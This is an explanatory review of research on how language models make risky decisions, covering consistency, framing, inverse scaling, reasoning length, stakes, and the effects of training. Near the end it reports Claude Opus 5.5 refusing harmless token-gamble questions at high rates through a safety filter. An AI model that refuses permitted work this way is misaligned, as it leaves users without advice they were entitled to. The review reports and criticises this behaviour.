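| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | reasoning | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | conversational | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | reasoning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |
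| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | conversational | 215 / 121 | 4.8 / 1.3 |

When the odds were stated, every reasoning model chose more consistently than every conversational one. Ge and colleagues conclude that people and most of the leading models have similar risk preferences, and that the groups differ mainly in consistency.

The data support the point about consistency much better than the point about tastes. GPT-5.1's estimated growth of value is 0.87, and a value below 1 indicates caution. Yet the study's 95% interval for that estimate is 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate and indicates a liking for risk. Both sets of fitted tastes lead to the same choice in all three pairs, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. The estimates for people are just as fragile. Under a more standard version of the same theory, their growth of value is 0.04 instead of 0.87, which would be extreme caution.

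### Training, or thinking before the answer?

The last six rows of the table give the best evidence about training, because they pair models of the same size from the same developer. In all three pairs, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was closer to *economicus*. Larger models also tended to be closer to it, and slightly more like people, but size mattered less than training. The mathematical Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was far more consistent with stated odds than the conversational one with 30 billion.

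Ge and colleagues also tried to find at which training stage the split appears. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models, has published copies saved after each of three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The second, preference tuning, uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the third, reinforcement learning, rewards answers that pass a check. When the odds were stated, the Think model already had a consistency of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 309 and 130 for the Instruct model. The later stages did not change this pattern much, so the researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the main source of the split.

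If training for reasoning made the Think model's choices more consistent, exposure to examples of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the Instruct model had trained on them too. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's technical report on these models, the Instruct model's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model. Its developers then trained it on answers without written reasoning, and it stopped producing any. Starting from the Think model still raised an early version's average score on a set of benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, so some of the ability carried over, but the consistent choices did not.

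The results for past payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the fine-tuning hypothesis. After fine-tuning, the Olmo Think model had a consistency of only 22 for gains and 11 for losses on those questions. Preference tuning raised these to 1,000 and 824.

A simpler explanation is that a reasoning model calculates the expected values before it answers, while a conversational model often can't. The prompts told every model to reply with "A" or "B", in some cases followed by an explanation, so a conversational model that follows the instructions has to choose before it writes any calculations.

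Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Sparks of Rationality*. They used two small Qwen3 models whose thinking can be turned on or off without changing the trained model. The models chose between a sure $10 to $100 and gambles with an expected value 5% to 15% higher or lower. The researchers did not tell the models to maximise money in this task. With thinking on, the models switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble as the gamble's expected value overtook it. With thinking off, the rate of gambling often hardly depended on expected value. These results suggest that reasoning training helps mainly by getting the model to think before it chooses, and that much of the benefit disappears without that thinking.

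Thinking did not remove every human-like habit. On a version of Ellsberg's urn question, most of the models almost always bet on the urn with a known 50:50 mix of colours rather than the one with an unknown mix. This preference does not lower expected value if the unknown mix is equally likely to favour either colour, so calculating expected value gives no reason to drop it.

A change of role had a larger effect. When the prompt asked the 4-billion-parameter model to imagine being a frightened person, it almost never gambled, even with thinking on. When the prompt described anger, the model more often accepted gambles whose expected value was below the sure amount. It was arguably following instructions, since the prompt asked it to act out the emotion. Still, a few sentences in the prompt may be enough to stop a model from maximising expected value when it does so by default.

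### From stated odds to past payoffs

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience instead of from a description. Ge and colleagues tested for a similar effect in language models by replacing the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They call the resulting change in choices the description-history gap. This comparison tests the model's beliefs about the payoffs as well as its rule for choosing, because the model has to estimate the chances or averages itself.

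The gap was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading conversational models moved much further from *economicus* and became more like people. People instead moved slightly closer to *economicus* when they saw past payoffs.

Nearly all the open models moved a long way from *economicus*, including those trained to reason, so the statement in Ge and colleagues' summary that reasoning models behave similarly in both formats does not hold for them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's consistency fell from near-perfect to 7 for gains and 0.8 for losses. At a consistency of 7, an undistorted chooser would take the better option in pair 2 only about two thirds of the time. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-7B-Think kept high consistency, so any departures they made from *economicus* were mostly systematic, not random.

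The length of the lists is probably not the obstacle. Even 100 payoffs per option is far less text than these models can handle, and many models chose better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

Short histories are also poor evidence. In pair 1 the true expected values differ by only 0.36, and in nearly half of all 20-payoff histories the option with the lower expected value would have the higher average. A model that then picks the option with the higher average is choosing sensibly on the evidence but still picks the worse gamble. *Economicus* presumably uses the averages in the lists too, since GPT-5.1 could otherwise hardly have stayed so close to it. An investor judging a fund by 20 months of returns has the same problem, which better arithmetic doesn't solve.

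### Asking for an explanation

Ge and colleagues compared three instructions: give only the letter of the choice, add one sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. For most models, the single sentence brought choices closer to *economicus* than no explanation did. The mathematical explanation often did worse than the single sentence, although one might expect a request for mathematics to make a model favor the option with the higher expected value.

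Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because both kinds of explanation moved it away from *economicus*. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models. The mathematical request changed the choices of Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think, but the one-sentence request did not.

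Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training respond to the request by writing more but don't reason any better. The order of the answer may matter just as much, because all three instructions ask for the letter first. A model that complies therefore writes its mathematics after it has chosen, too late to affect the choice. Ge and colleagues did not test the reverse order. In the token game, early OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking before answering, so this disappointing result is not a reason to stop asking for calculations.

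### Advice in realistic wording

Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are insensitive to the difference between gains and losses, which they call framing. But their loss version replaces a chance of winning 100 with a chance of losing 100, which changes the outcome itself, while true framing changes only the description. Two studies from late 2026 tested true framing and found that it still has large effects.

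*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version mentions a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another mentions a 40% chance of no positive financial outcome. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

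The answer changed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%, and all other changes were into or out of "uncertain". In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read about the chance of success and said no when it read about the chance of failure.

| Model | Does it reason before answering? | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
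| GPT-4o-mini | no | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | can, but setting not reported | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | can, but setting not reported | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | yes | 21.6% |

GPT-4o-mini was by far the most sensitive, but GPT-4.1-mini, which is also conversational, changed its advice less often than GPT-5. Reasoning therefore does not predict stability here. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most telling case, because it was close to *economicus* in the gambles and still changed about a third of its advice. (In a smaller test with more natural wording, it changed 14.1%.)

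The two results are compatible because the advice questions don't give enough information to calculate an expected value. The user gives the chance of a good outcome but not how good it would be, or how bad the alternative would be. "Uncertain" is therefore often a reasonable answer. The wording might also carry some information, since a person who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried than one who mentions the chance of success.

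Even so, the models could have treated the two versions alike just by subtracting 40 from 100. When Zhang and colleagues stated both percentages in the prompt, the share of answers that changed between versions fell from 34.2% to 6.7% in three of the models, about the rate at which answers differed when the same prompt was repeated. Telling the models to work out the second percentage themselves and ignore the wording helped much less, leaving 22.8% of answers changed.

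*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models on problems closer to the classic ones. In one example, an outbreak threatens 600 people, and one programme saves 200 for certain while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme. Models chose the safe option less often in the loss version, by 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

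These results are consistent with those of Ge and colleagues, because five of the six models answered directly by default and the researchers turned off Gemini's thinking so that it would too. The gap was smaller when models could first read two cards with more details about the options. But most of those details counted against the gamble, so the models may have become more cautious without becoming less sensitive to wording.

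*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) is the hardest study to reconcile with a general benefit from reasoning. It used 30 short management scenarios, each in two versions differing only in a detail that should not matter, and measured how far that detail moved the answer on a scale of 7 or 11 options. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with thinking on and off, and compared a reasoning model with a conversational one from both DeepSeek and Qwen. In all four families, thinking models shifted slightly more on average, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

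Changes between gain and loss wording moved all seven models tested, in the opposite direction to people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were among them, and both had hardly departed from *economicus* in the gambles. With five scenarios for each kind of bias, this is thin evidence about any one bias, and the answers were ratings, not choices between gambles. (Whether thinking for longer helps is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

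Ge and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that reasoning models choose consistently when the question contains the numbers for a calculation. It does not show that they ignore irrelevant wording in general, so the findings do not conflict. Problems like the outbreak give the numbers and change only the description. They would test whether this consistency extends to true framing effects, but Chandramouli and Gernand did not include reasoning models in their study.

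## When does more size or longer reasoning make judgement worse?

Models usually perform better as they get larger or reason for longer, but sometimes they perform worse, which is called inverse scaling. In the clearest case involving bets, from 2022 and 2023, larger models were more likely than small ones to call a bad bet a good decision because it had won. Later, models of even greater size got these questions right. Longer reasoning makes answers worse on some puzzles, but the little evidence on risky decisions shows no clear effect.

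### A bad bet that wins

Suppose a player accepts a gamble with a 90% chance of losing 100 and a 10% chance of winning 50, and wins. The gamble's expected value was 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 50 = −85, so accepting it was a bad decision judged by the odds, which were all the player had to go on. People often call such a decision good because it turned out well, a habit that psychologists call outcome bias.

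The hindsight neglect task consists of 315 questions of this kind. An anonymous entrant submitted it to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest drew 99 entries, eleven of which won a prize, according to its organisers (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

Each prompt begins with ten solved examples, all answered correctly based on expected value. But in every example, the player also wins when the expected value is positive and loses when it is negative. The expected value and the result disagree only in the final question. The invented prompt below has the same design, with two examples instead of ten.

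| | Gamble | EV | Result | Good decision, by the odds? | Good decision, by the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 80% chance of losing 60, 20% chance of winning 10 | −46 | loses 60 | no | no |
| Example | 25% chance of losing 20, 75% chance of winning 200 | 145 | wins 200 | yes | yes |
| Question | 90% chance of losing 100, 10% chance of winning 50 | −85 | wins 50 | no | yes |

The examples fit both rules equally well, so a model could learn either one. Judging by the result is easier because it takes no arithmetic. On the final questions, a model that judges by the odds scores 100%, one that guesses scores about 50%, and one that judges by the result scores 0%.

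### How accuracy fell and rose again

The smallest models in the contest were guessing and scored about 50%. Scores dropped below that in models whose training took around 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a thirtieth of what the largest GPT-3 model needed. The smaller models never could weigh the odds, so the larger ones had not lost that ability. They had started to spot wins and losses. Noticing that the answers in the examples match the results takes some skill, and in that sense the fall in accuracy came from an increase in capability.

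Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, repeated the test on Google's PaLM models. The largest took over four times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. They also tried adding a further solved question to the prompt, with and without written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Parameters | Original prompt | With a further solved question | With the same question and its reasoning |
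|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7 | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| 8 billion | 20.0 | 14.0 | 56.5 |
| 62 billion | 44.8 | 61.3 | 90.8 |
| 540 billion | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.1 |

With the original prompt, accuracy fell and then rose as model size increased, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. Extrapolating from the two smallest models would have led to the wrong prediction that the largest would do very badly. The three largest models were trained on the same amount of text, so size is the likely reason for the recovery.

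Wei and colleagues suggest that the task of working out a bet's expected value contains an easier one, understanding how the bet turned out. In their account, small models can do neither, medium-sized models can do only the easier task, and the largest can work out the expected value. They call this speculative and did not test the two abilities separately. However, the last column of the table fits the idea, because a single example of the right reasoning removed the dip.

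Another version, which added an example question from the task itself with its correct answer, was less effective. That answer contradicted the result of the bet, which should have ruled out judging by the result, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 20.0% to 21.3%. The 62-billion-parameter model improved more, from 44.8% to 62.5%.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) showed a similar pattern in OpenAI's models. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, before GPT-4 reached 100%. This is weaker evidence about size than the PaLM results. McKenzie and colleagues doubted whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as its predecessors, and they did not know whether the version tested had also been trained on human ratings.

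Of the eleven winning tasks, PaLM showed U-shaped scaling on six, improved steadily on one, and still got worse with size on four. In one of those four, the model must redefine a familiar symbol, for example π as 462, and then give the first digit of its new value. PaLM's accuracy on this task fell from 71.5% in the smallest model to 44.1% in the largest.

In comments on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the 2022 announcement of the first winners, some readers doubted that hindsight neglect revealed an error. They argued that the prompt is ambiguous, because a model that continues a pattern has no reason to prefer one rule over the other. The organisers replied that the people they had hired to check a sample of the questions agreed with every intended answer, but conceded that many people would probably judge by the result and that clearer instructions might help. The objection has some force for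 models trained only to continue text, as most of those in the contest were. But users can easily give a model misleading examples by accident, and they will then get the wrong answer even if the examples also fit the rule the model followed.

Hindsight neglect is no longer a problem for leading models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on the task, and most scored close to perfect however long they reasoned. The task is still used as a standard example of inverse scaling, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

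### Longer reasoning about risky decisions

Kraishan, whose management scenarios the previous section described, also tested whether more reasoning makes answers less sensitive to irrelevant details. He made 12,350 calls to seven models, with reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). Most models did not follow the limits closely, so he also recorded their average token use.

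| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | cannot turn reasoning off | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | cannot turn reasoning off | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only the Haiku results allow a real comparison of different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5.1 in effect had two settings, off and on, and the other two models reasoned for about the same length regardless of the limit.

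Kraishan's score is the change in the average answer between the two versions of a scenario, divided by the length of the scale. If the average moves from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-option scale, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. The score is positive if the average moves in the direction typical of people, and negative if it moves the other way.

Three of the six biases in the study concern risk. The average score was −0.336 for gain and loss wording and −0.586 for loss aversion. It was −0.070 for escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing project because of what you have already spent on it, so on average the models leaned slightly towards giving up on such projects. Only the result for wording was statistically reliable, and the loss aversion results varied widely between scenarios.

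None of these scores moved reliably towards zero as reasoning increased. In Haiku, the average size of the shift across all six biases changed by 0.003 for each doubling of the tokens used, which is indistinguishable from no change. In GPT-5.1 it rose by 0.008 per doubling, but this reflects the difference between no reasoning and about 118 tokens, only a few sentences. The study therefore provides little evidence about current models that reason for many thousands of tokens before an important decision.

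The loss aversion score is also hard to interpret. Kraishan suggests that a risk-neutral chooser would produce the same negative score. But he counts any shift between the two versions of a scenario as a bias because he takes them to contain the same relevant information, and in that case a risk-neutral chooser would not shift. If his suggestion is right, the largest "bias" in the study may partly reflect sound calculation.

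Thinking did help the small models that Tak and colleagues tested, but those tests used gambles with no surrounding story, while the management scenarios often contain nothing to calculate.

### How longer reasoning can do harm

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In some experiments, they told models how much to reason. In others, they let each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The second method gives weaker evidence of harm, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more as it tries to correct it.

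Reasoning went wrong in several ways, one of which was distraction. In a typical question, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

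Another was mistaking a simple question for a famous problem. The researchers wrote trivial questions that resembled well-known paradoxes, such as the one about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday. The models tried to solve the paradox instead of answering the question. Adding distracting statements made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

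The third is the most relevant to risky decisions. Models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. Showing the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. In the hindsight neglect task, the examples caused the mistake, so examples help when they separate the right rule from the wrong one.

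Gema and colleagues did not test choices between gambles, but accuracy on their ordinary arithmetic problems hardly changed with the length of reasoning. This suggests that longer reasoning would not worsen choices between simple gambles with stated odds. Predicting grades is more like deciding whether to invest in a friend's business, where there are many plausible considerations and no stated odds. In a decision like that, a model that reasons for longer could give weak evidence too much weight. Its probability estimates would then be wrong, and a sound rule for choosing would not correct them.

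### When the prompt is to blame

In hindsight neglect, the ten examples in the prompt misled the larger models. A prompt can also put large models at a disadvantage without misleading examples. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

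Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief (under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading). The instruction raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' accuracy by only 3.1 points, so the small models' lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. On the mathematics problems and one of the two sets of science problems, the large models moved ahead. On one reading test, where answers depend on combining several sentences, the gap did not shrink.

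This improvement is probably overestimated. Hakim chose the large models partly because they tended to overthink, so he says the result is an upper bound. He also selected the problems because large models had failed on them, so any new prompt that changed their answers was likely to produce some improvement. The two reversals are based on at most 13 and 11 problems. Still, the small models' accuracy barely changed, which chance alone would not explain well. At least some of the large models' failures came from how they answered, and a different prompt could prevent them.

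None of the problems involved bets, and with gambles an instruction to be brief could backfire by leaving no room for the calculation.

### Learning from lucky and unlucky results

In the hindsight neglect task, models judged bets that somebody else had already taken, and they could mistakenly judge a bet by its result only because the prompt stated it. A model deciding whether to bet doesn't know the result yet, so the task doesn't show that larger models choose worse bets. But an agent reviewing its past decisions does know the results, so it could make the same mistake. Many agents now do such reviews, writing notes after each task and reading them before the next.

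*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such notes let a chance result affect later choices. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one with a past success rate of 80–93% and the other with a rate of 50–70%. The records were long enough that the better tool remained the better choice after one more failure. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then saw the full record, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

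Across eleven current models, new sessions given an earlier session's lesson about a failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Sessions given an irrelevant note instead chose it only 0.4% of the time, although they still had the record of the failure. So the models could give one bad result appropriate weight when they had the record, but were less able to do so once an earlier session had turned that result into advice. A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect.

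Some of these choices were not clear mistakes. When the record did not say that failures were independent of one another, a recent failure might be a sign that the tool had broken. The effect was much larger in that case, but a smaller effect remained when the record said they were independent.

The effect was not always smaller in more capable models. It was clear in six models, including large ones such as Qwen 3.8 Max and Mistral Large 4. It was below the study's threshold of 10 percentage points in all five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even the small Claude Haiku 5.5.

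Past cases can also influence current models when the recorded outcomes are wrong. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide refund and insurance claims under written rules, and showed them three similar past cases. Under rules invented for the study, changing the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 54 percentage points, and the rates of Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna by about 31 points each. The researchers picked claims that were close calls for DeepSeek, so the effect on ordinary claims would be smaller.

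Better instructions for writing the notes reduced the problem in Nakayashiki's experiment. One version told the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and the worse tool's share fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Another used the same neutral wording after successes and failures and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change, and the share fell to 3.1%.

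## Do more capable models take more risk, or less?

More capable models don't consistently take more or less risk. OpenAI's newer models came closer to risk neutrality in a small fixed gamble, but leading models become more cautious when the sums are large, and several are more cautious when they choose on a person's behalf. A model's caution seems to depend more on who trained it and how than on how capable it is.

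### Larger sums

Mikaelson and colleagues offered six models a coin flip that paid either 50% or 150% of an average payoff. They raised the average in steps from $10 to $10 million, so the largest gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million.

All four leading models became more cautious as the sums grew. GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to a risk premium of about −8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from about −5% to about −15%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from about −10% to −24%, so it treated a sure $7.6 million as equal to the largest gamble. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, had risk premiums within 4% of zero at every level of stakes.

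Caution that grows with the stakes is reasonable for many people. Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings and values money logarithmically, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Their risk premium would be almost zero for the $10 gamble and about −13% for the $10 million one. Opus 5's caution at $10 is harder to justify, because someone who values money this way would be that cautious only if their total wealth were about $15.

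Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. The models may have learned the pattern from data about people, who also become more cautious as real stakes rise. Or training for safe behaviour may make a model more careful when the consequences are greater. Capability is a third possible cause, but the two neutral models also come from different developers than the four cautious ones, which could explain the difference instead.

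Maverick was not neutral in every test either. In a separate set of bare gambles with average payoffs between 4 and 200, it became more cautious as the stakes rose. On the same gambles, the newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek reacted less than their predecessors to the size and spread of the payoffs, while the newer Llama and GLM models reacted more. So newer models are not always more sensitive to stakes, at least when the amounts are small.

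### Choosing for someone else

Mikaelson and colleagues also had nine models play the 20-token gamble, either for themselves or on behalf of a person or another AI system whose preferences they estimated. The table shows the certainty equivalents in tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
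| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

The first five models adjusted their caution to the recipient, and all were most cautious for a person. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 would give up about a fifth of the average payoff to avoid risk on a person's behalf. The other four did not reliably distinguish between recipients. They include GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 as well as Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, so capability does not predict which models adjust.

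Most people are risk-averse, so a model trying to predict a client's wishes should become more cautious. The test cannot show whether the five models thought extra tokens were worth less to a person or followed a more careful rule with someone else's property. It also doesn't show that the other four ignore clients in general, because they may have seen no reason to be careful with tokens that have no use outside the game.

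A follow-up therefore attached consequences to the tokens. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant either more processors or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of the 42 comparisons with usable data, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to either consequence for AI systems, but its certainty equivalent fell by 0.67 tokens when a person stood to gain money. Opus 5 responded to the consequences for AI systems but not to the money for a person, perhaps because it was already so cautious when choosing for people. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of the three.

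The effects of the recipient and the consequence added up. Gemini's certainty equivalent was 0.39 tokens lower for a person than for itself, and the money lowered it by another 0.67, for a total of 1.06. The models were still responding to a description, since the prompts did not try to convince them that anyone would receive anything.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every time it was asked to choose tokens for itself, and 69% of the time when asked to choose them for a person. These refusals are poor evidence about the model's attitude to risk, because refusing is different from choosing the safe option, although the researchers describe the refusals as more extreme risk aversion. A safety filter produced them without giving a reason, and in one scenario the refusal rate fell from 89% to 1% when the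 prompt listed the sure option first. The refusals are still a problem for anyone who wants advice from the model.

### Does alignment training make models cautious?

Developers use alignment training to make models helpful, honest and harmless. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested whether this training also changes how models handle risk. They trained versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model with little prior alignment training, on about 60 pairs of good and bad answers for each of the three goals. In one pair, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer is a refusal.

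The version trained on all three goals described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers, while the original usually described itself as risk-neutral. The trained version also moved money from a stock-market fund to government bonds, and instructing it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

The training also seems to have changed the model's forecasts. In another task, the model read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and scored how much each company was likely to raise its investment. The average score fell from 0.124 in the original model to 0.001 in the version trained on all three goals. That version's scores, on their own, no longer predicted what companies spent, while versions trained on a single goal predicted spending better than the original. If a model declined an investment because its forecast was too low, an observer could easily mistake that for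 risk aversion.

This is a striking result from 180 training pairs, but it comes from one small model. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a comparison version on the same amount of unrelated text, so they cannot tell how much of the effect came from the ethical content. One of their main measures is also ambiguous. They asked how much of $10 a model would put into an asset that is equally likely to double the money or lose it all. The average return is zero whatever the amount, so a risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer one amount over another.

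*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) found a much smaller effect when it compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The models answered a 13-item personal finance questionnaire under a neutral prompt and under prompts that called for boldness or caution. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The last column shows how often the best-fitting utility function predicted the model's choice in a separate test with pairs of lotteries.

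| Model | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Cautious prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

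With the neutral prompt, both instruction-trained models scored a little lower than their base versions, the same direction Ouyang and colleagues found. But all six models fell in the "average" band for people. The questionnaire also gives high risk scores to some risk-neutral answers. One item offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option gets the highest risk score, but it also has the highest expected value, $5,000.

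Instruction training had a larger effect on how much a prompt could change the model's scores. The instruction-trained Llama's scores differed by more than 27 points between the bold and cautious prompts, while the base version's differed by about 10. The caution that Ouyang and colleagues could not easily remove may therefore be specific to their method. Their examples rewarded ethical answers, whereas ordinary instruction training also teaches a model to do what the user asks.

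The last column suggests that some models have no fixed attitude to risk. If no utility function predicts a model's choices well, its average willingness to gamble is a poor guide to its next decision. The low figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is surprising, because the mathematical Qwen model was highly consistent in Ge and colleagues' gambles. However, some of Wang and colleagues' lottery pairs had equal expected values, and a model that maximises average payoff may have chosen arbitrarily in those. The results are also weak evidence about training on human feedback. The study's summary treats its last two models as examples of such training, but developers specialised one in mathematics and trained the other to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

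Wang and colleagues then tried to give models a chosen risk attitude. They picked a utility function, which in practice could come from a survey of the client, and generated the choices it implies. Putting up to 40 of these choices in the prompt gave unstable results. Telling models to be bold or cautious moved them in the right direction, but not by a controlled amount. Training them further on the choices worked most reliably. A developer can therefore change a model's risk attitude without making the model larger or better at reasoning.

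### Differences between developers' models

Leading models released around the same time differ widely in how much risk they take. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six such models and 100 people three tasks: flying a simulated drone in hidden winds, deciding how urgently patients need treatment, and dividing money between safer and riskier assets. Each participant also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers compared participants' risk-taking at the same level of perceived danger, to separate how much risk they accepted from how dangerous they thought the situation was.

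The models ranked in the same order in the medical and investment tasks, from most cautious to boldest: Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. In the drone task, Grok 4 was the boldest, and the other five kept their order. This is good evidence that the ranking of those five is stable, although the ratings are an imperfect measure of belief. If one model rates a situation 80 and another rates it 60, the first will look bolder even when both act alike. In the drone task, the models also gave their ratings after the flight, so the ratings may reflect how the flight went.

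Sun and colleagues conclude that capability and risk attitude are independent. Their results show that models of roughly similar capability can have different risk attitudes. Showing independence would also require comparing weaker models with stronger ones, but all six models they tested were leading models from about the same period.

Poker gives a partly different ranking. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, first against copies of themselves and then against one another. They measured how often each model chose to put chips in before any shared cards appeared. Against its own copies, GPT-5.4 did so in about 45% of hands, compared with about 18% to 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenAI's model was the boldest in both studies, but Google's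 and Alibaba's models, which were in the bolder half in the medical and investment tasks, were among the most cautious at poker. The two studies used different model versions, so the change may come from the models as well as from the game.

At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 8%, compared with an equal share of about 17%. This does not establish that bold play gained chips overall, because the study's outcome measures leave out the chips lost in other hands.

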